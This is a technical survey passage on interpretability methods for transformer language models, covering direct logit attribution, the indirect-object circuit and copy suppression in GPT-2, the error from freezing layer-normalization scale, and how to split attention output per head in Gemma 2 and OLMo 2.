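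Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to the task, of which five have large direct effects. The 26 include eight backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are removed. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when they mean-ablated everything outside this circuit. But the list is not complete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart.

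Wang and colleagues also tested their account by changing the text. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence with another mention of "Mary" lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. Adding a sentence with another mention of "John" instead gave a difference of 3.64 and an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

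### Passing attribution back through later layers

Path patching needs a suitable second sentence and several runs for each head and receiver. Some newer methods are meant to trace indirect contributions from a single run. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) start from each component's DLA and divide that score among the earlier components that supplied its inputs. They keep the attention weights from the original run and repeat the division until they reach the embeddings. They split a head's score equally among its queries, keys and values.

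They tested this on 100 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. Starting from the name movers, they ranked earlier heads by how much of the score each one received. S-inhibition heads appeared among the contributors to the queries every time, with a median rank of 1, but among the contributors to the keys only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by patching.

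However, these rankings leave out layer 0, whose components scored high on almost any sentence. When Chen and colleagues switched to sentences in which no name repeats, layer 0 components appeared among the contributors about as often as before. Heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but those in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, appeared only about 15 points less often. Other components appeared up to 19 points less often, so the comparison separates the circuit from the rest clearly in layers 2 to 6 but less clearly in layers 7 and 8. It also requires a matched sentence, which the method was meant to avoid.

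*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes a target vector, rather than a score, backward through the model. It starts with the unembedding vector of the correct token and replaces each layer's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. At every layer and position, this gives a vector $t$ that estimates which direction a head should write in to raise the final logit once later layers have responded. A head's score is the dot product $w \cdot t$, where $w$ is what the head writes. DLA instead uses the same unembedding vector for every head at the last position and ignores how later layers respond.

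Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 IOI sentences. The rank correlation was 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads that have almost no effect, so that tiny errors change their order. If 124 heads stood at the extremes of both rankings and the other 900 were in random order, the correlation would be about 0.32, which supports their explanation. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the two methods always gave the same sign. The ordinary correlation over all heads, which gives more weight to large effects, was 0.80.

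But a researcher who has only the propagated scores doesn't know which heads have an effect, since that information comes from patching. The 70% overlap between the two methods' top 20 heads is a better guide to how well the scores work on their own. Jantsch and colleagues did not include DLA in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well DLA would have done on the same model.

In another test on the same task, they used the propagated scores to rank heads and MLP neurons together, zeroed them all, then restored them from the top of the list. With a tiny fraction restored, the right answer's probability rose above 140% of its normal value, then fell as components that oppose the answer returned. That fall lowered the method's overall score to 86.9. Ranking only attention heads, by the size of their activations, did slightly better overall, with a score of 92.9, but the propagated scores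 found a small set of sufficient components much sooner.

### Choosing the target

All of these scores depend on which logit, or combination of logits, one attributes. With a single logit, a head gets credit even for a shift common to all tokens, which changes no prediction. Chen and colleagues remove such shifts by subtracting the average unembedding vector $\bar u$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$\frac{(u_t - \bar u) \cdot w}{s}.$$

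The centered score measures how much the head raises the target's logit compared with that of an average token. The paper describes it as measuring how much the head raises the target's probability, which is not always true. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.4 and all other tokens together 0.1. A head then raises the logit of "Mary" by 1 and that of "John" by 2, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The average change over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens is close to zero, so the centered score for "Mary" is about 1. But the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.31, because the logit of "John" rose more.

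For a small write, the change in the log-probability is instead approximately

$$\frac{\big(u_t - \sum_v p_v u_v\big) \cdot w}{s},$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. This subtracts an average that gives likely tokens more weight. In the example it gives 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) = −0.3, which has the right sign. The actual change is −0.49, since the write isn't small.

A logit difference needs no centering, because adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change it. But a head's measured contribution then depends on which token is compared with the correct one. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.2 and 11.9, that attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Like the first head in Adhikari's model, each adds almost nothing to the logit difference between the two names, but it does add to the difference between "Mary" and a word such as "the".

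A logit difference also doesn't show which of the two logits a head changed. A head that lowers "John" by 2 gets the same score as one that raises "Mary" by 2. Using the logit of "Mary" alone would distinguish them, but the first head would then score zero despite making "Mary" more likely. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses heads that lower rival tokens' logits, because it uses only the correct token's logit. Their example, the negative name movers, doesn't fit well, because those heads lower the correct name's own logit and the method should therefore give them negative scores. Reporting the two names' logits separately shows which one each head changed.

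Direct logit attribution uses logits because, unlike probabilities, they add up over heads. Suppose only two tokens are possible and they start with equal logits. A head that raises the first token's logit by 2 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.88. A second head with the same write would have the same effect alone. Together they increase the probability to 0.98, a gain of 0.48, which is less than the 0.76 sum of their separate gains.

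Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, encountered this problem in a method for detecting unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents. They measure how much a layer's whole attention block changes the probability of a token, and then divide this change among the heads:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{attention}} \cdot \frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_h$ is the head's contribution to the token's logit. They chose exponentials because dividing in proportion to $z_h$ becomes unstable when the contributions sum to almost zero. The shares now add up correctly, but they are always positive. If two heads contribute 2 and −1 and the block raises the probability, the second head gets about 5% of the credit for an increase it worked against. This division would therefore hide a head such as 10.7 in any layer that raises the probability overall.

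### Copy suppression in head 10.7

DLA shows that head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit, which makes the head look harmful. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers like this one help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it reduces the model's prediction error on average.

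McDougall and colleagues explain this as copy suppression. Earlier parts of the model often predict that a word from the text will occur again. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love". Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Copying is nearly always right in these sentences, so the task contains almost no cases where the head helps.

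Hedging can reduce a model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word) even when its first guess is usually right. Suppose there are two possible next words and the model's guess is right 80% of the time. If the model always gives its guess a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.93. A head that lowers that probability to 0.80 reduces the average loss to 0.50, but it has a negative attribution for the correct word in the 80% of cases where the guess is right.

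To check the explanation, McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of predictions on which head 10.7 had the greatest effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. 80% of the sample met this definition.

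They then examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would make its own logit one of the ten most suppressed. They also gave the head a query made from one token's unembedding vector, which represents a confident prediction of that token, and measured how well it matched every token's key. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the same token's key. They note that this simplified setting doesn't fully reflect the inputs the head receives in practice.

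The main test removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It splits the head's write by source token and keeps only the 5% of source tokens most strongly predicted to come next, as measured by the logit lens. From each piece, it keeps only the part that lowers the source token's own logit, and it replaces the rest with averages. If this barely changes the model's predictions, copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does.

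They measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With $D_{\text{kept}}$ for the divergence from the normal predictions when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ for the divergence when they mean-ablate the head's whole direct effect, the share they explain is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

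Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%. So most of the unexplained part comes from things the head writes other than the suppression of the token it attends to. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the share was 88.1%.

The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. The test also doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly or weakly, because it uses the head's attention weights from the normal run.

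Removing the head's direct effect also changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the hedging explanation, but McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form, and hedging could be a side effect of learning to correct careless copying. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models. In GPT-2 small, 10.7 also had the strongest tendency of any head to lower the correct next token's logit in repeated sequences of random tokens, so its negative attribution isn't specific to names.

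## GPT-2 with and without layer normalization: how far the frozen-scale approximation is off

Direct logit attribution (DLA) only approximates a head's direct effect because it freezes the scale of the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, the average error is about half the average effect, but that figure doesn't show how often DLA ranks heads in the wrong order.

### Why the division doesn't fold into the weights

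GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gains and offsets.

Researchers can fold the offsets into neighbouring weights, along with the mean subtraction and the gains, because the offsets $\beta$ only add a constant vector $W\beta$ to the output of whatever matrix $W$ reads the result. No fixed matrix can do the division by $\sigma$, because doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma$ (ignoring $\epsilon$) and leaves the result unchanged, whereas a matrix would double its output. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that layer normalization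 and RMSNorm both reduce to this division once the rest is folded in.

### What removing a write does to a logit

Let $x$ be the final stream with its mean subtracted, $s$ its scale and $u$ a token's unembedding vector with the gains folded in. The token's logit is $\ell = u \cdot x / s$, apart from any constant that the model adds after dividing. Subtracting a write $w$ leaves the stream $x - w$, which has a new scale $s'$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare the two quantities

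$$\mathrm{DE}(w) = \frac{u \cdot x}{s} - \frac{u \cdot (x - w)}{s'}, \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{s}.$$

The new logit is $\ell' = \frac{s}{s'}\,(\ell - \mathrm{DLA})$, so the logit changes by

$$\ell' - \ell = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{s}{s'}\,(-\mathrm{DLA}).$$

The first term rescales the whole logit. The second is the change in the head's own contribution, which drops from its DLA to zero, expressed in the new scale. If a researcher replaces the write instead of removing it, the change in its contribution takes the place of $-\mathrm{DLA}$. The direct effect is $\ell - \ell'$, and subtracting it from the DLA gives the error:

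$$\mathrm{DLA} - \mathrm{DE} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)(\ell - \mathrm{DLA}).$$

So the error depends on how much the scale changes and on how much all the *other* components contribute to the logit.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose the model divides the final stream by its length. The embedding is (1, 2), and heads A, B and C write (0, 6), (2, 0) and (1, −5). The total is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the token with unembedding vector (1, 0) has a logit of 4/5 = 0.8.

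| Component removed | DLA | New length | $s/s'$ | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 3.16 | 1.58 | −0.149 |
| Head A | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.40 | 3.61 | 1.39 | 0.245 |
| Head C | 0.20 | 8.54 | 0.59 | 0.449 |

DLA ranks B above C, but C has the larger direct effect. Most of C's write points against the rest of the stream, which keeps the stream short. Without C, the stream's length is 8.54, and dividing by this larger number shrinks the contributions of the embedding and head B. Removing B shortens the stream, so the remaining contributions grow by 39%, which partly makes up for the loss. This effect accounts for some of the self-repair that researchers observe after ablations. The embedding's direct effect has the opposite sign from its DLA.

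The DLAs add up to the logit of 0.8, but the direct effects add up to 0.55 because each removal changes the scale differently.

Head A scores zero on both measures only because (4, 3) and (4, −3) have the same length. If A wrote (0, 9), the total would be (4, 6) and the logit 0.55. Removing A would then raise the logit to 0.8, so A's direct effect would be −0.245, but its DLA would still be zero.

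### Getting the exact effect from three cheap measures

The new scale depends only on the write's length and its projection share. Expanding $\lVert x - w \rVert^2$ and dividing by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ gives

$$\left(\frac{s'}{s}\right)^2 = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{share}(w) + \left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)^2 .$$

For head C, with a share of −0.44 and a norm ratio of 1.02, the right side is 1 + 0.88 + 1.04 = 2.92, and 8.54/5 is the square root of 2.92. A researcher can therefore calculate a head's exact direct effect from its norm ratio, projection share and DLA, without running the model again. With layer normalization, the researcher must first subtract the mean from each vector.

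In a real model, a single head changes the scale much less than in the example. Suppose a head's write is 5% as long as the final stream and has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Its share is 0.015, and removing it gives $s/s' \approx 1.014$. On the indirect object task, where the average logit difference is 3.56, this head would have a direct effect of 1.98 if its DLA were 2, and −0.02 if its DLA were 0.03. Freezing the scale hardly matters when the DLA is 2 but gives the wrong sign when it is 0.03, so the top of a DLA ranking is more reliable than the middle.

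The error is larger for larger logits. If the researcher instead attributes a single logit of 15, the same two heads have direct effects of 1.82 and −0.18.

### Training GPT-2 to do without normalization

If the model divided by a constant, $s'$ would equal $s$ and DLA would be exact. Heimersheim produced such a version of GPT-2 small in 2024. Replacing $\sigma$ everywhere at once with its average over a few prompts broke the model irreparably, even though $\sigma$ varies little between inputs at most positions. The prediction loss stayed above 20 or became NaN.

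Heimersheim therefore switched off one normalization at a time, training the model on web text for a few steps after each. The normalization before the value vectors was more sensitive than the one before the queries and keys, so he treated them separately and removed the one for the values later. The first token and end-of-text tokens have a much larger $\sigma$ than others, so he initially gave them their own constant, which he removed toward the end of training.

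The whole process took about two hours on one graphics processor. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a normal GPT-2 small with the same extra training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, the two scored 29.5% and 30.0%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed a difference.

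Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed normalization before the MLPs first, layer by layer, then before the queries and keys, then before the values, and finally before the unembedding. They removed each normalization by fixing its divisor at the current average of $\sigma$. They also added a training penalty that pushed the final stream toward the same $\sigma$ at every position. GPT-2 small needed 300 training steps, and they had removed the last normalization by step 104.

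As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of training, with normalization and without the penalty. On web text, the losses for GPT-2 small were 3.10 for the original, 3.01 for the control and 3.08 without normalization. The model without normalization had a lower loss than the original because of the extra training. Its loss was still 0.07 higher than the control's, and more training did not close that gap.

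Normalization also limits how large a model's loss can get. A normalized vector with $d$ entries has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the token's unembedding vector, plus a constant. A fixed divisor removes this limit. On 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the largest model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The high average came from three passages containing tabs and similar characters that didn't occur in the training text. The loss on single tokens in these passages reached several million. Baroni and colleagues filtered out passages with such characters for their later tests.

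The models without layer normalization also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalization, nearly ten times that of other tokens, but stays between 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token also falls, from 55% to 45%. A head's exact attribution in the new model may therefore not be the correct value for the same head in the original.

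### An average error of 49%

To measure the error, Baroni and colleagues calculated the DLA and the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, using the logit of the token that actually came next. They divided the average size of the error by the average size of the direct effect:

$$\frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|} \times 100\% .$$

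| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Control with extra training | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Without normalization | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The last row follows from the algebra, so it mainly confirms that the calculation was right. The first two intervals overlap too much to show that extra training made the error worse.

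An error of 49% may or may not change the ranking of the heads. If every head's DLA were 1.49 times its direct effect, the error would be 49% and the order would still be correct. For heads A, B and C above, the error is 58%, and two of the three are in the wrong order. Baroni and colleagues note in a footnote that the error was not consistently proportional to the effect, which rules out a simple common factor. A rank correlation between the two measures would show how much the order changes, but they report only the average error.

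The 49% figure was also measured on single logits. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector changes $\ell$, and therefore the error, but it doesn't change the predictions or the difference between any two logits. In the two-dimensional example, if we compare the original token with the one whose unembedding vector is (0, 1), the heads' DLAs are −1.2, 0.4 and 1.2 and their direct effects are −1.2, 0.48 and 0.79. The error drops from 58% to 20%, and the DLAs rank the heads correctly. The 49% may therefore overstate the problem for studies that use logit differences, such as the work on indirect objects.

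### The greater-than study

An earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), compared logit readings with direct effects and found little cause for concern. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The correct completions are two-digit numbers above 32, and the model gave these far more probability than the others. To see which years a component promotes, the study multiplied the component's output by the unembedding without normalization. The relevant heads mostly raised the logit of the start year, 32, which is not a valid answer, and the last few MLPs used this information to raise the logits of later years.

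To check whether normalization might distort these readings, they patched a component's output from a sentence whose start year ended in 01 into the direct path to the logits, let the model normalize as usual, and recorded the change in each year's logit. They show the results for the most important neurons in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's 12 MLPs. The pattern of favoured years stayed essentially the same, and only the magnitudes differed. They add that the readings for whole MLPs and attention heads can be reproduced the same way.

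The two findings are compatible. For one component on one input, $s/s'$ is the same for every year, so a small change in scale hardly alters which years the component seems to favour. But $s/s'$ differs between components, which can change how they rank. Hanna and colleagues also replaced each output with one from a very similar sentence, which probably changed the scale less than removing the output would have. Their readings didn't include the scale, so the magnitudes would have differed even if the scale had stayed constant. Their check supports using logit readings to find out what a component favours, but it is weaker evidence that these readings rank components correctly.

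### Dividing by the wrong length

Applying the final normalization to each head's write separately is a worse error than freezing the scale. It divides each write by its own scale instead of the scale of the whole stream, so the score no longer depends on how much the head writes. In the two-dimensional example, the embedding would get 0.45 and heads A, B and C would get 0, 1 and 0.20. These scores add up to 1.64, but the logit is 0.8. A head that wrote only (0.001, 0) would get the same score as B.

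Bhargav and Gu (2024) describe such a calculation in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. They trained a three-layer transformer on sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. They normalized each head's output, applied the unembedding and took the dot product with the correct next vector. The scores were positive in the first layer, close to zero in the second and negative in the third. They suggested that the first layer overestimates the next vector and the third corrects the overestimate.

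Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign, so the opposition between the first and third layers is real. But whether the first layer overestimates depends on how much it adds, which these scores don't measure. A score near zero in the second layer means that the writes are nearly at right angles to the target, but they could still be long. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the second layer's head outputs with their averages, the model's squared error doubled from 0.0001 to 0.0002, though they consider these values very close.

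Correct attributions add up to the logit, so a wrong divisor is easy to test for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) runs this test while studying why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids. It divides every layer's attention and MLP output by the root mean square of the complete final stream and checks that all the terms sum to the forbidden word's logit. The study's first version had a different normalization error, in which the logit lens normalized the stream twice at the last layer. The second normalization multiplied each entry by its gain again. Without gains it would have changed nothing, because the vector would already have had the standard length.

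Even with the right divisor, comparing prompts needs care because each prompt has its own scale. On prompts where the forbidden word was the model's natural answer, the last MLP contributed 12.4 to that word's logit when the model used the word anyway and 9.7 when it complied. A smaller scale in the failures can't fully explain this gap, because it would also have enlarged the contribution of the last layer's attention, which was smaller in magnitude in the failures (−0.8) than in the successes (−1.2).

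### Neurons that act through the scale

Some components affect the output almost entirely through the scale, so their DLA can't show what they do. The known examples are neurons in the last MLP. A neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons whose vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But their writes lengthen the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. This makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens.

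Suppose the stream is (4, 3, 0) and the vocabulary has only two tokens, with unembedding vectors (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Dividing the stream by its length, 5, gives logits of 8 and 6, so the first token has a probability of 0.88. Now a neuron adds (0, 0, 5). Its DLA is zero for both tokens, but the length rises to 7.07, so the logits fall to 5.7 and 4.2 and the first token's probability falls to 0.80.

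To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared the effect of ablating a neuron when the scale stays frozen with the effect when the model recomputes it. They used

$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with frozen scale}}{\text{effect with recomputed scale}},$$

which is 1 for the neuron in the example. They avoided ranking neurons simply by the size of the effect that passes through the scale, because a neuron that strongly raises one particular token also writes a long vector and would score high too. The neurons that wrote most in the ignored directions also had the largest share of their effect through normalization. They found a similar group in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

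If these neurons affect predictions only through the scale, they should have no effect when the divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 medium. They looked for neurons with large output weights that affect all logits about equally, and the same three ranked highest in the original, the control and the model without normalization. In the original, replacing all three activations with their averages reduced the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3%, while the loss changed by 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control. Without normalization, neither entropy nor loss changed, although the neurons still wrote in much the same directions.

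These results qualify an argument Heimersheim made in 2024. He reasoned that since GPT-2 small can learn to work without normalization with little loss in performance, freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. He acknowledged that the original model fails completely when every scale is replaced by an average, but this isn't direct evidence against DLA, which freezes only the final scale, at its value from the same run. However, the original model could still have used normalization even if it can learn to work without it, and its confidence neurons did. For those neurons, freezing the scale hides an effect on the model's confidence that barely changes the average loss.

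The models without normalization are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the change in behaviour. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the control version of GPT-2 small, its entropy fell to the level of the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

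The scale formula applies to attention heads as well as neurons. A head that writes in directions the unembedding ignores would also have a DLA of zero but could still change the model's confidence. Comparing the head's DLA with its exact direct effect would reveal this.

Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how each patch would change the output without running it separately. On 480 indirect object sentences, the estimates for patches to the residual stream were no more accurate in the model without normalization than in the control, although many researchers had blamed normalization for the method's errors. The effects of these patches pass through later layers, where attention's softmax and the MLPs remain nonlinear when the normalization divisor is constant.

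## Gemma 2 and OLMo: models that normalize attention output before adding it

GPT-2 and Llama normalize the copy of the residual stream that an attention block reads, but they add the block's output to the stream unchanged. Each head therefore writes its projected output, $W_O r$, to the stream. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize the attention output before adding it, so what a head writes in these models differs from $W_O r$.

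Let $x$ be the stream before the attention block and $N$ a normalization. The table shows the stream after the block.

| Models | Stream after the attention block |
|---|---|
| Original transformer, BERT | $N(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$ |
| GPT-2, Llama, Qwen | $x + \mathrm{Attn}(N(x))$ |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | $x + N_2(\mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x)))$ |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | $x + N(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$ |

*Gemma 2* (Riviere, Fiedel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) moved the normalization from the input to the output to make training more stable. Earlier OLMo models, including the OLMo-7B that Guo and colleagues measured, normalized only the input.

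Papers name these layouts inconsistently. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) uses "post-normalization" for the layout in the first row, while the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses "post-norm" for the extra step in the third. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls the third layout a sandwich norm. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 under one name, although Walsh and colleagues state that OLMo 2 normalizes outputs instead of inputs.

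OLMo 2 normalizes its queries and keys but not its values, which it computes from the unnormalized residual stream. If one token's stream vector becomes ten times as long, its value vector does too, and the token contributes more at the same attention weight. Llama and Gemma 2 normalize the input before computing values, which removes this difference in length.

### One gain for all heads in a layer

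At one position, let $p^h = W_O^h r^h$ be the projected output of head $h$, and let $a = \sum_h p^h$ be the sum over the layer's heads. With $\gamma$ for the learned gains, RMSNorm gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a) = \gamma \odot \frac{a}{\mathrm{rms}(a)} = \sum_h g \odot p^h, \qquad g = \frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(a)}.$$

The head's write is therefore $w^h = g \odot p^h$. The vector $g$ differs between layers and tokens, but all heads in a layer share the same $g$ at a given token. The split is exact on a given run because $\mathrm{rms}(a)$ is then a fixed number. Gemma 2 uses $1+\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$.

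*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives this split for Gemma 2 and also divides each head's term among source tokens. Its formula puts the gains of both normalizations at the front. A correct implementation applies the input gains before the value matrix and the output gains after the output matrix, because the order of scaling and matrix multiplication matters when gains differ between coordinates.

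Suppose a layer has two heads with projected outputs (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the normalization divides by length. (RMSNorm's result would be longer by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ here.) The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the layer adds (0.6, 0.8). The first head writes (0.6, 0) and the second writes (0, 0.8). Normalizing each head's output separately would give (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

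Without the second head, the first head's output is the whole sum, and its write becomes (1, 0). So removing the second head takes away (0, 0.8) and adds (0.4, 0), although the first head computes the same output as before.

Removing head $h$ multiplies the other heads' writes by $\mathrm{rms}(a)/\mathrm{rms}(a - p^h)$. The earlier formula for the final normalization's scale gives this factor if $a$ replaces the final stream and $p^h$ replaces the write. The effect can be much larger here than at the final normalization because a head may supply most of its layer's output but only a small part of the final stream. In a layer of 32 heads whose outputs are equally long and mutually perpendicular, removing one head lengthens the others' writes by 1.6%. If one head has a share of 0.9 and the rest of the output is perpendicular to it, removing that head more than triples the others' writes.

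### Short outputs can become long writes

Multiplying all the projected outputs in a layer by the same number leaves every write unchanged. If the two heads in the example produced (0.003, 0) and (0, 0.004), they would still write (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). The small constant that prevents division by zero matters only when the outputs are even smaller.

This normalization changes what it means for a head to be inactive. In Llama, if every head in a layer attends to a sink token with a short value vector, the layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, normalization would scale up that small output. A head in these models can write little only if its output is small compared with the layer's total or lies mostly in coordinates with small normalization gains.

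If all the gains equal $c$, the attention output has length $c\sqrt{d}$ at every token, so we learn nothing by comparing its length between texts. Arcee's Trinity Large starts training with output gains of $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 64$, every block would initially add a vector of length 8. After training, the gains differ between coordinates, so the length can vary with the direction of the normalized output.

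The shared gain also affects averages over tokens. In the example below, all learned gains are 1, and the last two columns give the lengths of the two heads' writes.

| Token | rms of the layer's output | Head A's output | Head B's output | A's write | B's write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.05 | 0.70 | 1 | 2.05 |

Head A has the longer average output, but head B adds a longer vector to the residual stream on average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues averaged norms over tokens before dividing by the layer's average, so their relative scores for OLMo-2 could misrank heads in this way. Their measurements of accuracy after zeroing heads are still valid, since those depend only on which heads they removed.

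Comparing head outputs by their length before normalization can misrank heads from different layers, even at a single token. Suppose a head in layer 5 has an output of length 1 and the layer's rms is 0.1, while a head in layer 20 has an output of length 5 and its layer's rms is 2. With gains of 1, the layer 5 head writes a vector of length 10 and the layer 20 head writes one of length 2.5.

### How large the error was in practice

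The additive check from *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* failed on Gemma 2 when it used the raw outputs of the attention and MLP modules. The median relative error was 0.94, so the discrepancy was almost as large as the change in the stream. Recording both outputs after their normalizations reduced the error to $8.0 \times 10^{-8}$.

This mistake is easy to make because the same layer name refers to different things in different models. In the usual code, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the attention output in Gemma 2 but the input to the MLP in Llama and Qwen. The study therefore identifies Gemma 2's layout by checking for normalizations both before and after the MLP. This rule would not detect OLMo 2, which normalizes only after the MLP.

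In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made the corresponding correction for individual heads in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Without the gain, the heads' contributions added up to 3.05 times what they should have. Multiplying each contribution by $\gamma/\mathrm{rms}$ brought the ratio to 0.9999. The ratio was 1.0008 on Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't need this correction.

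Reblitz-Richardson replaced all the uncorrected per-head results. The correction did not change the study's main patching result, because patching swaps vectors and leaves the normalization to the model.

### Checking that the parts sum to the stream

Anyone can run this kind of check on a new model:

1. Using 32-bit arithmetic, record the stream just before and just after the model adds the attention output, at a number of tokens and in every layer.
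2. Add up the writes of all heads in the layer. Include the output bias if there is one, multiplied by $g$ if the model normalizes the output.
3. Subtract this sum from the change in the stream. Divide the length of what remains by the length of the change.

The result should be around one part in ten million. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the median over sentences and layers rather than the maximum, because the ratio becomes huge wherever a block adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This happened at one block in Qwen2.5-1.5B even though the decomposition was correct.

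The same check can reveal multipliers unrelated to normalization. The Granite models, for example, multiply the attention and MLP outputs by a constant before adding them to the stream.

Comparing whole vectors is safer than comparing a single number such as their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so the ratio of their lengths is 1, but their difference has length about 1.4.

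Even if the parts add up exactly to the attention output, that doesn't show that each part belongs to the right head. For example, if a researcher cuts the finished output into 12 slices and assigns one to each head, the slices add up exactly but aren't what the heads wrote.

### Intervening before the heads are mixed

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this mistake in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. To ablate a head, the code zeroed 64 of the 768 entries in the attention block's output. But the output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so every entry can contain contributions from all 12.

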